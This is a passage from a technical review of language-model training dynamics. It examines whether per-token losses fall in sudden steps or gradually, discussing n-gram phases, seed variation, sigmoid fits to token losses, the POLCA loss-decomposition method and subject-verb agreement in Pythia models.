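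Abilities can also get worse while average loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a Pythia model with 160 million weights on indirect object identification. The model's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell below chance and then recovered. Over the same period, its average loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint tested, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. Researchers who look only for sudden improvements would miss such reversals.

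### Word frequencies first, then refinement

Chang and colleagues generated text from their models at three points in pretraining. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the passages contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models could generally complete a sentence coherently.

The probabilities followed a similar progression, which the researchers traced with n-gram models. These models predict a token by counting how often it follows the previous few tokens. A unigram model uses only the overall frequency of each token, a bigram model also uses the token before it, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. The language models' predictions were most similar to the unigram model's around step 1,000, and then to those of the bigram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

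Suppose a token makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text, follows the previous token one time in 20, and has a probability of one half given the whole passage. A model that learned these facts in turn would lower its surprisal at the token from 15.6 bits to 10, then to 4.3, then to 1. So the loss on even a token in a fairly ordinary context can drop several separate times, and each drop may be sudden or gradual.

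This also explains why frequency accounts for so much of the age of acquisition. For a token that ends at 1 bit, the halfway point is 8.3 bits, or a probability of about 0.3%. The model can reach that probability for a very common token by learning only the token's frequency, long before it uses the context well enough to predict the token. The measure also makes the age of acquisition misleadingly early for tokens that the model never learns, because a curve that hardly falls gets halfway to its lowest point almost immediately. Chang and colleagues found 122 tokens that were in the earliest 1% to be acquired and also in the 1% least likely to follow the previous four tokens. For 96% of them, the model never did more than 5% better than chance.

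They summarise language model learning as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of less likely predictions, using longer contexts and more subtle abilities. The evidence for this order is strong. "Gradual" describes the change in the predictions as a whole well, but not necessarily the change in each token, since many tokens continued to fluctuate late in training while the aggregate loss levelled off.

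The early stage also makes abrupt changes harder to count. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its loss starts near 10.8. In the model that *Copying Before Suppression* tested, the loss had fallen by about 7.1 at step 1,000, which is 0.7% of the run. It fell by only another 1.1 by step 10,000. Even if it fell by a further 0.5 by the end, the first 0.7% of training would account for 82% of the total improvement. Under a criterion that required 80% of the improvement to happen within 1% of the run, the aggregate loss itself would therefore count as abrupt. To avoid this, researchers need to require a flat stretch before the fall, or start measuring after the model has learned the word frequencies.

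### One step or several

In the quantization model, the loss on a monogenic token depends on a single quantum and should fall in one step, while the loss on a polygenic token depends on more than one quantum and can fall in several. Michaud and colleagues looked for both kinds of token by recording the losses of seven Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, on about 10 million tokens of text. They plotted the loss on each token against model size, so their main examples show how loss differs between finished models, not how it changes as one model trains.

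"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" found tokens on which the loss dropped at a single model size and stayed low. More typically, the loss fell at several sizes. If the quantization model is right, most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several learned skills help predict them. But this judgement came from inspecting many curves without a threshold for what counts as a single drop, so it gives no estimate of the proportion of each kind.

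Each curve has only seven points, and neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so an improvement spread evenly over a doubling in size could look like a step. Michaud and colleagues also warned that a sharp drop could be noise, because they had only one training run for each size. Among 10 million tokens, even rare flukes would produce many clean-looking steps. They suggested training several models of each size with different random seeds and checking whether the average loss falls smoothly as size increases, though averaging could also hide real jumps.

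The losses also differ from those in the parity experiments. In the simplest version of the quantization model, losses form two clusters, but Michaud and colleagues found no such clusters in text. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with much higher losses, typically 5 to 10 bits. The quantization model could still be right if the losses before and after learning vary from token to token.

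*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) fitted straight lines to the loss curves of individual tokens in OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, and classified each token as improving, getting worse or stagnating. Some tokens that got worse in a smaller model got worse and then improved in larger ones. The curves from models of different sizes largely overlapped when compared at the same aggregate loss instead of the same amount of computation, which supports a shared order of learning. However, a straight line can't distinguish a sudden fall from a slow one, and the categories covered only about 60% of tokens. The rest included curves that swung up and down too much to classify, so the categories may have missed some of the most abrupt changes.

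In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a trained model with about a billion weights on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text. They tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. It stayed low on 51%, fell on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%. These proportions apply to a trained model adapting to a new subject, so they may be very different when training starts from random weights. Even so, the share of tokens learned abruptly can depend a lot on which tokens researchers count. For example, if the loss had fallen abruptly on 10% of all the tracked tokens, that would be 38% of the tokens that improved.

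### The same phases in different models

The early n-gram stages appear in more than one kind of network. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, trained on two collections of text. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, two designs without a transformer's attention heads.

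They measured the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences absent from the training text. They then tried to predict these probabilities from how common each word is, how likely it is after the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

The importance of word frequency rose sharply at first. It then declined while the previous four words became more important, and finally both levelled off. All the models went through these phases, though at somewhat different times. When word frequency was most important, the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variation in the models' predictions. They explained less after that, but always at least 50%, even in the largest models.

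This is a strong result about the overall pattern of predictions, but it doesn't show much about whether learning is abrupt, because the percentages describe differences between words at one checkpoint. A model could get most of these differences right by giving common words like "the" higher probabilities than rarer ones like "lane", whether its predictions for individual words change suddenly or gradually. The unexplained part also likely contains much of what interests interpretability researchers. It was largest in the biggest Pythia models late in training, and Michaelov and colleagues note in a conference poster that scores on standard tests mostly rise after models have learned 5-grams.

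### Consistent curves and random onsets

Michaelov and colleagues found almost identical patterns across seeds. In the models they trained themselves, the correlation between predictions was at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even between different architectures. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs of the smaller Pythia models, also reports highly consistent training dynamics, apart from a few outlying runs. But Baherwani and colleagues, using models of the same five sizes with ten seeds each, found that the same abilities appeared at different times in different runs, or never. These appear to be the same runs, so a difference between the models can't explain the conflict.

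Part of the explanation is probably that two runs can be highly correlated overall and still differ greatly on a few tokens. Suppose the surprisal of different tokens has a standard deviation of 4 bits. If one run gives the right token a probability of 90% and another gives it 1%, they differ by 6.5 bits. But if this happened on one token in 1,000, it would lower the correlation between the runs by only about 0.001. A few abilities could therefore appear at very different times in the two runs without visibly changing the correlation.

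Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used a measure that is more sensitive to such differences. For each context, they compared everything that two runs with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ predicted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\theta'}(s)},$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $s$. It is zero when the two predictions are identical. Two models that both rank tokens by frequency but differ in confidence can have a correlation close to one, but their divergence will be above zero.

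They applied this to five seeds of each of the five smaller Pythia sizes. The runs became more alike between about steps 16 and 256, as they learned word frequencies. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, although each run's loss was still falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. By the end, runs with different seeds made similar predictions for common words and function words such as "of". Their predictions varied more for rare words and content words, such as nouns, and on rare tokens the runs were less alike than before training.

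Both findings can be true because predictions are consistent across runs for the common tokens that make up most text and vary more for rare ones. But Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens, and they measured how much runs differed at each checkpoint, not when each run learned a particular token. Their result makes it plausible that rare abilities appear at different times in different runs, but doesn't demonstrate it.

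The time scale could explain some of the remaining difference. Chang and colleagues' correlation of 0.84 between ages of acquisition is for logarithms of steps. If those ages had a standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 logarithms, two runs would still typically differ by a factor of about 1.9. One run might reach a token's halfway point at step 20,000 and another at step 38,000, which looks much less consistent on a linear axis. The two studies also measured different events. Chang and colleagues' halfway point often comes while the right token is still very unlikely, whereas Baherwani and colleagues recorded when it became the model's top choice. The halfway point may come at a similar time in every run even if the token becomes the top choice at different times.

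The choice of task probably also matters. A random token from ordinary text usually has many clues to it, so a model can get better at predicting it in several ways. When a model has to copy a string of numbers, it has few clues apart from the earlier copy. But among Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, even small models could complete a repeated word fairly early in training. Abrupt learning also doesn't always happen at random times, since induction heads form at similar times across seeds.

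Differences in units, time scales and tasks probably explain much of the conflict, but not necessarily all of it. Wang reports that the loss on individual tokens fell sharply at similar times in three runs, but three runs are few, and the curves shown are representative examples. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that outcomes across seeds formed separate clusters even when they used continuous scores.

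Researchers could test this by following the same randomly chosen tokens through all ten seeds of one Pythia size and comparing when the loss on each token fell. They would need to separate common tokens from rare ones, and tokens that had already appeared in the passage from those that had not. If the timing of sharp falls varied more between seeds than the timing of gradual ones among equally common tokens, random timing would be connected to abruptness itself. If the variation depended only on how common the tokens were, rarity would be the better explanation. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is close enough to reveal differences of tens of thousands of steps between runs.

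## A test of whether token losses fall in steps

Wang and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the view that most learning is gradual. They fitted S-shaped curves to the losses on individual tokens and concluded that a language model learns each token mainly in one short interval, and that the aggregate loss looks smooth because these intervals come at different times. They based this claim on measurements of fairly large models trained on ordinary text, whereas the quantization model assumes that learning happens in steps.

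Wang and colleagues consider three explanations for the power law in the aggregate loss and argue for the third. First, the power law could come from the training process as a whole, for example from the optimizer or the schedule that sets the size of each update. Second, the loss on each token could follow a power law of its own. Third, the model could learn different tokens at different times, so that the shape of the aggregate curve depends mainly on how many tokens the model is learning at each point.

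### Fitting a step to every token

For each token in a fixed set of held-out text, they fitted the curve

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $a$ is the position on the axis, such as the training step. The loss starts on a plateau, falls by $\Delta_i$, and ends on a second plateau at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The learning time $\tau_i$ marks the middle of the fall, and the sharpness $\lambda_i$ determines how quickly it happens. If a token's loss falls from 6 to 1 with a sharpness of 0.001 per step, the middle 80% of the fall takes about 4,400 steps. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, had already used such curves to describe abilities that networks learn from synthetic data.

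The slope of the fitted curve is a bell-shaped pulse, which peaks at the learning time and has an area of $\Delta_i$. Averaging the pulses of all the tokens gives the rate at which the aggregate loss falls. Wang and colleagues simplified this by giving every token the same average pulse $g$ and letting only the learning times differ:

$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the spectrum of learning times, meaning the density of tokens that the model learns around each point $\tau$ in training. The integral is a convolution, which places a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adds up the copies. If the result matches the measured rate, the aggregate curve depends mainly on when the model learns each token.

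The researchers trained models with 290 million to 6 billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens of text, in more than 110 runs. They applied the same analysis along three axes.

| Axis | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | One model with 1.5 billion weights | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs of a small model | 1–35 billion tokens |
| Model size | Models of different sizes | 10 billion tokens each |

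Only the training-step axis tracks a single model as it learns. On the other two axes, a token's "learning time" is an amount of data or a model size, and the points come from separate runs, so a sharp fall doesn't mean that any one model learned the token suddenly. Most of the 110 runs therefore provide little evidence about whether learning is abrupt. The main evidence comes from the 300-billion-token run and two extra runs with different seeds.

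The paper is also inconsistent about its models. Wang and colleagues describe the 1.5-billion-weight model in the main text as dense, meaning that all its weights take part in every prediction, but they write in an appendix that the main experiments use mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. This probably makes little difference to the argument, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which type they used.

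### Many early tokens and a long tail

The spectrum of learning times was heavy-tailed, with the model learning many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. When Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the average pulse looked much the same in every group. They then used the spectrum and this shared pulse to reconstruct the rate, which closely followed the measured rate on all three axes. In their checks on dense models, they report $R^2$ values of 0.955 to 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match.

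The learning times also followed a sensible order. On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics, then explicit reasoning and question answering, and finally code. It learned rare tokens later than common ones. For each token, the researchers measured how much of the preceding text the model needed to get 90% of the benefit of the full context. Average learning time rose steadily with this length, even beyond 256 tokens.

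To explain the long tail, Wang and colleagues suggest that language has levels, and that each higher level has many more possible patterns, each occurring less often. If each level has twice as many patterns as the one below, each pattern occurs a third as often, and learning time triples, then the share of text that depends on a level shrinks by a third from one level to the next, and the density of learning times falls as $\tau^{-1.37}$. Their account also assumes that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned every pattern needed to predict it. This amounts to assuming that the token's loss falls in a single late step, although learning some of the patterns usually improves the prediction.

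### Changing when the model learns

Wang and colleagues tested their account further on a task whose difficulty they could control. They trained a small transformer for 400,000 steps on arithmetic modulo 23, with expressions of ten lengths, and computed the loss only on the answer. When all lengths were equally common, the aggregate loss fell almost in a straight line and showed no clear power law. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last. Its loss on a typical answer stayed near the level of guessing, then fell within a limited interval and ended near zero.

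They then resumed training from saved checkpoints with different data. In one experiment, they moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had learned early to examples it was due to learn soon. The model reached a target loss 2.3 times faster when training resumed from step 100,000, 3.4 times faster from step 200,000, and 5.6 times faster from step 300,000. Learning times moved earlier, while the height of the pulses barely changed. Adding examples that the model had learned long before, or wouldn't learn until much later, helped little or not at all.

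This is good evidence that learning times affect the aggregate curve, but weaker evidence that learning in general is abrupt, because a partial solution earns little credit in modular arithmetic, as in the parity puzzles. The order in which examples were learned was also only partly fixed. Their positions in that order had a correlation of 0.87 between runs with different mixtures of short and long expressions, and varied more for examples learned late.

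The experiment on ordinary text was similar but had a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues trained a reference model and estimated when it learned each of a billion tokens. They ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they went back to step 2,000 and continued training with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest. The validation loss fell about 11% faster than with the original mixture.

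This improvement doesn't depend on the tokens being learned in steps. When a sample has many learning times in a certain window, its loss usually falls a lot during that window. Researchers could find such samples by comparing the losses at two checkpoints, without fitting any curve. The reweighting would probably help in much the same way if the loss on those tokens declined steadily between the two checkpoints.

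### How long a step takes

An S-shaped curve with sharpness $\lambda$ completes the middle 80% of its fall in $2\ln 9/\lambda$, or about $4.39/\lambda$. Wang and colleagues report a median sharpness of 0.313, which gives a width of about 14.0 units. They don't state the unit, so this width can't be converted into a share of the run.

The share of the run taken up by the median fall depends heavily on the unit. If one unit were a billion tokens, the fall would take 4.7% of a 300-billion-token run. If one unit were the gap between checkpoints and there were 100 of them, it would take 14%. If one unit were a single training step, the fall would take 14 steps, almost certainly too fast to measure from saved checkpoints. For 80% of the median token's fall to happen within 1% of the run, the run would need to last at least 1,404 units.

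If the pulses share a shape, and late tokens have pulses as narrow as early ones, then the later a token is learned, the sharper its learning looks relative to the time elapsed. With a width of 14 units, a token learned at unit 20 takes about 2.1 times as long to get 90% of the way as to get 10%. For a token learned at unit 200, the ratio is only 1.07. In the two-layer network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, by contrast, a mode with a tenth of the strength takes ten times as long to rise. A constant width in ordinary text would therefore be equally hard to explain with that theory and with the kernel regime, where slower modes also have proportionally wider curves. The result would be interesting, provided that it doesn't come from the fitting.

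### Whether gradual learning would pass the same tests

An S-shaped curve can also fit gradual learning closely, because either of its two plateaus can lie outside the measured period unless the fitting procedure prevents it. If a token's loss falls in a straight line throughout training, a sigmoid can match it to within 1.5% of the loss's total fall. The middle 80% of that sigmoid's drop would take 2.2 times as long as the whole run. A sigmoid centred well before the first checkpoint is close to an exponential decay towards a constant, which is exactly how a mode's loss falls in the simplest smooth theories.

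Power laws are only somewhat harder to fit with a sigmoid. If a token's loss is proportional to $t^{-1/3}$ and is recorded at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, an exponential decay towards a constant, which is a limiting case of the sigmoid, accounts for about 94% of the variance. The remaining 6% would be easy to miss on a real token, whose loss also fluctuates between checkpoints.

Wang and colleagues don't report fitting gradual curves to individual tokens for comparison, though elsewhere they fitted power laws to the losses on whole samples of text. They rejected the idea that individual tokens follow power laws after looking at representative examples. They chose the plotted examples for their high signal, which makes a clean fall more likely. These examples show that some tokens in ordinary text have clear plateaus with a sharp drop between them, but not how common such tokens are.

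They also argued against the explanation based on the training process, because the same token behaved similarly in runs with different seeds. But a new seed leaves the optimizer and schedule unchanged. The step-axis run also increased the size of the updates over its first 10%, when language models usually learn a great deal. The researchers would have to change the schedule to find out whether it shapes the learning times.

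*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reaches a different conclusion about individual tokens. It tracks the loss on held-out tokens while training OLMo-2 models on different amounts of text. The curves were often noisy and had no obvious shape in common, but power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The smooth aggregate law appeared only after averaging over enough tokens. Since sigmoids can fit gradual curves quite well, and noise hides small misfits, the two studies might differ less in their data than in how they describe it.

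Individual losses may fall gradually because language models use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities and train on the logarithmic loss. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this combination alone can produce slow power-law learning. When the correct distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, both the loss and the gradient shrink as power laws, and the loss falls as $t^{-1/3}$. This mechanism doesn't require a spread of learning times, although the quantization model gives the same curve when $\alpha = 0.5$.

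The similarity of the pulses is less informative than it seems. If Wang and colleagues computed the pulses from fitted sigmoids, then every pulse has the same shape by construction and can differ only in height and width. Their similarity would then show only that average height and width don't change much with learning time. If they used the raw losses, lining the curves up at their steepest points could exaggerate a common peak, because it also lines up some of the noise.

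On the arithmetic task, a single shape captured 86.3% of the total energy (the sum of the squared values) of the average pulses at different learning times. But a single shape would capture about the same share for two equally large groups of Gaussian curves, all with the same energy, even if the curves in one group were 3.5 times as wide as those in the other. So the figure can be high even when how quickly the model learns differs considerably.

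Rebuilding the aggregate rate isn't a strong test of abruptness either. Suppose that learning times follow a power law, $p(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\gamma}$, and that tokens learned later are also learned more slowly, so that each token improves at a rate of $\frac{1}{\tau}k(t/\tau)$ for some curve $k$. The aggregate rate is then

$$\int \tau^{-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{\tau}\,k\!\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)d\tau \;\propto\; t^{-\gamma},$$

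whether $k$ is a narrow spike or a slow exponential decline, as long as the integral converges. In both cases, the aggregate rate has the same exponent as the spectrum. So although *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, like the proof by Ren and colleagues, derives a power law from sharp transitions, gradual curves of different lengths can add up to the same one.

Some tokens don't suit the method. A single sigmoid can represent only one main fall, so it can't distinguish a token that depends on one skill from a token that depends on several. If the loss drops once when the model learns word frequencies and again when it starts using context, the fitted curve can only match one drop or stretch across both. A token whose loss hardly changes has no meaningful learning time, because noise determines where the curve bends. Wang and colleagues also allowed $\Delta_i$ to be negative,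 since the loss on some tokens rises. Such a token still has a $\tau_i$, so unless it is left out, the spectrum includes the time its loss rose as a learning time.

They give no count of badly fitted tokens in ordinary text. Even on the arithmetic task, only 5,955 of 10,000 test examples had learning times within the measured range in both of the runs they compared. In at least one run, the model either learned the others too early to measure or hadn't learned them by the end. Some tokens in ordinary text are practically unpredictable, so the share without a usable learning time could also be large there.

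The evidence that a model learns different tokens at very different times is much stronger than the evidence that it learns each one abruptly. The midpoint of a loss curve can date when a token is learned even if the curve is gradual, so the finding that models learn code, rare tokens and long-range dependencies later holds whether or not the losses fall in steps. Even if the losses on different tokens followed the same curve, that wouldn't show that the model learns them by the same mechanism.

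Wang and colleagues discuss several limitations, including the computation the method needs, the small range of model families, and being able to reweight only whole samples, not single tokens. They don't discuss whether another curve would fit equally well. They state that their data and code are open, which would let other researchers fit power laws and multi-step curves to the same losses, and report what share of tokens each curve describes best and how much of the training run the falls take up.

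## Splitting the loss by example and by direction of weight change

Wang and colleagues split the aggregate loss into the losses on single tokens, but predicting a single token can still require several skills. To predict the second comma in "Paris, the capital of France, is", a model has to recognise that a noun phrase has ended and remember that it began after a comma. If the model learns these skills at different times, the two drops in the token's loss can blur into one long decline. Tokens that require unrelated skills can also have matching loss curves if the model learns those skills at the same time. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to separate such skills, assuming that learning a skill moves the model's weights in a particular direction.

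If a model had only two weights, its state would be a point on a sheet of paper, and each training step would move the point. Any movement is a combination of movements along two perpendicular directions, and a researcher can choose how to draw them. A model with 9 million weights has 9 million perpendicular directions, but the principle is the same. POLCA adapts the method in *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019), which divided each change in a network's loss among its individual weights. Lan, Liu and colleagues found that the movement of some entire layers raised the loss on balance, even while training lowered it overall. POLCA uses directions that combine many weights, and it divides the change in loss on each token separately.

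### From directions to groups of tokens

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions by curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Gur-Ari and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that after a short period of training the gradient lies mostly within a few directions of high curvature, about as many as there are classes in the dataset. POLCA therefore goes through a series of checkpoints and takes from each the direction of highest curvature that is perpendicular to those already chosen. The weights may just swing back and forth along such a direction, so the researchers discard any along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

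To a first approximation, the change in the loss on token $x$ credited to direction $b$ between one checkpoint and the next is

$$c_b(x) \approx \big(b\cdot\nabla \ell_x\big)\,\big(b\cdot\Delta\theta\big),$$

where $\ell_x$ is the loss on the token and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights over that interval. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. Suppose that the weights move by 0.2 along $b_1$ and by 0.1 along $b_2$.

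| Token | Slope along $b_1$ | Slope along $b_2$ | Credited to $b_1$ | Credited to $b_2$ | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The loss on each token falls by 0.1, so their ordinary loss curves look the same over this interval. POLCA distinguishes them because the movement along $b_2$ increased the loss on token A but did not change the loss on token B.

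The total change in loss is a property of the model, but how it splits depends partly on which directions the researchers choose. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns the same fall of 0.1 on token A into a rise of 0.15 along one and a fall of 0.25 along the other. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question.

The formula treats the slope as constant between checkpoints. This can be inaccurate along sharply curved directions, so the full method also corrects for curvature. POLCA then adds up the credited changes over the run to give each token a projected loss curve for each direction. Finally, a standard clustering algorithm works on each direction separately, grouping curves that lie close together and leaving out those that fit no group. A token that draws on several skills can therefore belong to several groups.

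### Finding the carry in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights, trained for 10,000 steps to add three-digit numbers. In their example, 907 + 526 = 1433, the units add to 13, so the model has to carry a 1 into the tens column. They tracked 5,000 answer digits and used 50 directions. They gave POLCA no information about which digits involved a carry, so they could check whether it would group those digits together.

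They also counted the clusters with a "hidden breakthrough". They dated each curve in a cluster with the formula from Chen and colleagues, which finds the point of greatest acceleration. A cluster counted if the average date across its curves came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
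|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Loss credited to single weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA with directions from shuffled checkpoints | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

The first column leaves out clusters dominated by carries into the thousands place, where a carry only means the answer starts with 1. In sums of random numbers, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so the ordinary loss curves did little better than chance. The best POLCA cluster consisted almost entirely of carries and contained 74% of the carries that the algorithm assigned to any cluster.

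Part of this advantage comes from having more attempts. The ordinary loss gives one set of clusters, while POLCA gives a set for each direction, and the table lists the best cluster from any of them. But the single-weight method had 50 weights to choose from, and its best score was still only 0.792. The researchers also tuned the clustering settings for this task, and chose high-curvature directions over several alternatives because those directions worked best on it. The score of 0.973 is therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

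Even so, the result is good evidence that POLCA's clusters aren't arbitrary. Carrying is a real part of addition, and POLCA found it without being given labels for it, though the ordinary loss curves don't reveal it. But this doesn't show that the model learned carrying suddenly. With random directions, POLCA found a cluster in which 90% of digits involved a carry, yet only 3% of its clusters had a hidden breakthrough. The losses on tokens that need the same skill apparently respond similarly to the same weight changes, which could happen whether the model learns the skill quickly or slowly.

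### Grammatical groups in Wikipedia text

For the test on ordinary language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with about 40 million weights on Wikipedia. Training lasted 14,000 steps and covered about 115 million tokens, which is as many as Pythia is trained on in its first 55 steps. They tracked 12,600 tokens and started with 30 directions, then dropped four along which the average loss rose. The reported settings are not quite consistent, because taking one direction every 750 steps would give only about 19 directions in 14,000 steps.

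The researchers labelled each cluster using the parts of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. A label was simple if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of the cluster. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then refined the labels by hand after looking at the most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. The refined labels include commas after parenthetical phrases, the word "of", and nouns within noun phrases. Along one direction, the curves for phrases that rename a noun mirrored those for similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list.

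These groups make sense, but it's hard to say how surprising they are. Each direction had several clusters, and it counted if just one of them had a simple label. Commas and common prepositions might also form groups under almost any method that sorts tokens by how a model learns them. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no comparable count for random directions on this text, so there is no baseline for the 22 out of 26. The method can also undercount, since labels based on parts of speech miss skills unrelated to grammar.

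The paper reports hidden breakthroughs along every direction in the English model, but doesn't give a share of clusters like the 0.355 for addition. Its charts cover a selection of directions and show some projected losses changing quickly while the ordinary loss looks smooth. The curves have only one point every 200 steps, or 1.4% of the run, so they can't show whether most of a change took less than 1% of the run.

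### Late bends and sudden changes

The claim that breakthroughs are frequent rests on a criterion that doesn't require a change to be quick. Suppose the projected losses in a cluster fell in a straight line for all 10,000 steps, apart from noise that was equally strong throughout. Each token's point of greatest acceleration would then be wherever the noise bent its curve most. Averaged over many tokens, that point would be around step 5,000, well past the threshold of 1,000, so the cluster would count as having a hidden breakthrough even though its losses fell gradually.

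Another problem is that the formula finds the largest upward bend, which is where a score starts to rise but where a loss stops falling. Unless the code reverses the sign, a projected loss that fell steadily from the start of training and levelled off at step 1,100 would pass the test too.

Random directions are the closest thing to a null test. If noise and clustering alone produced late dates, random directions should have given about as many hidden breakthroughs as high-curvature ones, but they gave 3.1% instead of 35.5%. High-curvature directions therefore show something that random ones don't. This could be learning, but it could also be oscillation, which Kangaslahti and colleagues expect along the directions of highest curvature. Dropping directions along which the average loss rose removes some of the oscillating ones, but the loss along a direction can oscillate and still end slightly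 lower. About nine in ten of the directions also came from checkpoints after step 1,000, which may favour late bends. Shuffling the checkpoints doesn't test for this, because the directions still come from the same checkpoints. A better control would be to apply the same analysis to a task that the model is known to learn gradually.

For each direction, the researchers also excluded from the clusters every token whose projected loss rose over the run, reasoning that the model didn't rely on that direction to predict it. This removed an average of 47% of the tokens in the addition test and 53% in the English test. If a direction had no systematic effect on most tokens, the projected loss would still rise by chance for about half of them, and the other half would stay in the clusters and look like improvement. Some of the remaining falls may also have come from movement that made other predictions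 worse.

Even when projected loss does fall abruptly, what the model can do may not change abruptly. For token A in the example above, a rise of 0.3 along one direction cancels most of a fall of 0.4 along the other. Something similar seems to have happened in the addition model. Along the second direction, which separated out carrying, the plotted projected losses reach about −4, but guessing among ten digits gives a loss of only about 2.3. Either movement along other directions added much of that loss back, or errors in the approximation built up over hundreds of intervals. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how much of the total fall in loss their 50 directions account for. They also don't report undoing the movement along a direction to see whether the model loses the skill, which would be a more direct test.

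The figure of 0.355 counts clusters regardless of their size, and it includes changes that happened after the ordinary loss had levelled off, when little of the loss was left to remove. It therefore doesn't estimate how much learning is abrupt. *Loss in the Crowd*, an earlier version of the work, presents frequent breakthroughs as a hypothesis, which fits the evidence better than the later paper's claim that its results show them.

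Nobody appears to have published a POLCA analysis of a larger model. Kangaslahti and colleagues name two obstacles. Computing high-curvature directions takes a lot of compute, and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints. They suggest that directions requiring less compute would work nearly as well, since the carries also showed up with random directions. That might be true for grouping tokens, but nearly all the hidden breakthroughs disappeared when random directions were used. Existing checkpoints may also be too far apart. Pythia's later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, compared with 1.6 million in the English test, and the approximation gets worse the further the weights move.

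### Splitting sentences by grammar

A simpler way to look for hidden changes in larger models is to sort the examples in advance. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) did this for subject-verb agreement, using ten seeds of each of the five smaller Pythia sizes. They tested whether a model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Some sentences had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the athlete near the bikes is".

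At first, the models nearly always preferred "is" to the less common "are", so they did well on singular subjects and badly on plural ones. Between about steps 128 and 512, their accuracy rose sharply on sentences like "the athletes near the bikes are" and fell sharply on sentences like "the athlete near the bikes is". The models had apparently begun to match the verb to the nearest noun. Later they improved on every kind of sentence. These opposite changes partly cancelled in the average score, so it improved more gradually.

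Michaelov and Arnett link these stages to the progression from word frequencies to longer contexts. The timing for verbs whose singular form takes up two tokens supports this. A model has to look back further to match the ending of these verbs to the noun, and the same changes generally came later. Michaelov and Arnett conclude that agreement is learned through a series of hidden breakthroughs, rather than suddenly or gradually.

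This is better evidence than POLCA's that an average can hide fast changes in behaviour, because the models are larger, the runs are repeated, and each curve measures something the model does. But how sudden the changes were depends on the measure. Steps 128 to 512 are only 0.3% of Pythia's training, but the amount of training completed quadruples between them. Accuracy changes only when one verb becomes more probable than the other, so the probabilities could have moved more steadily. Michaelov and Arnett describe their analysis as exploratory and note that sorting examples in advance would be harder for abilities that lack a theory like the one linguists have for grammar.

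## How facts accumulate during pretraining

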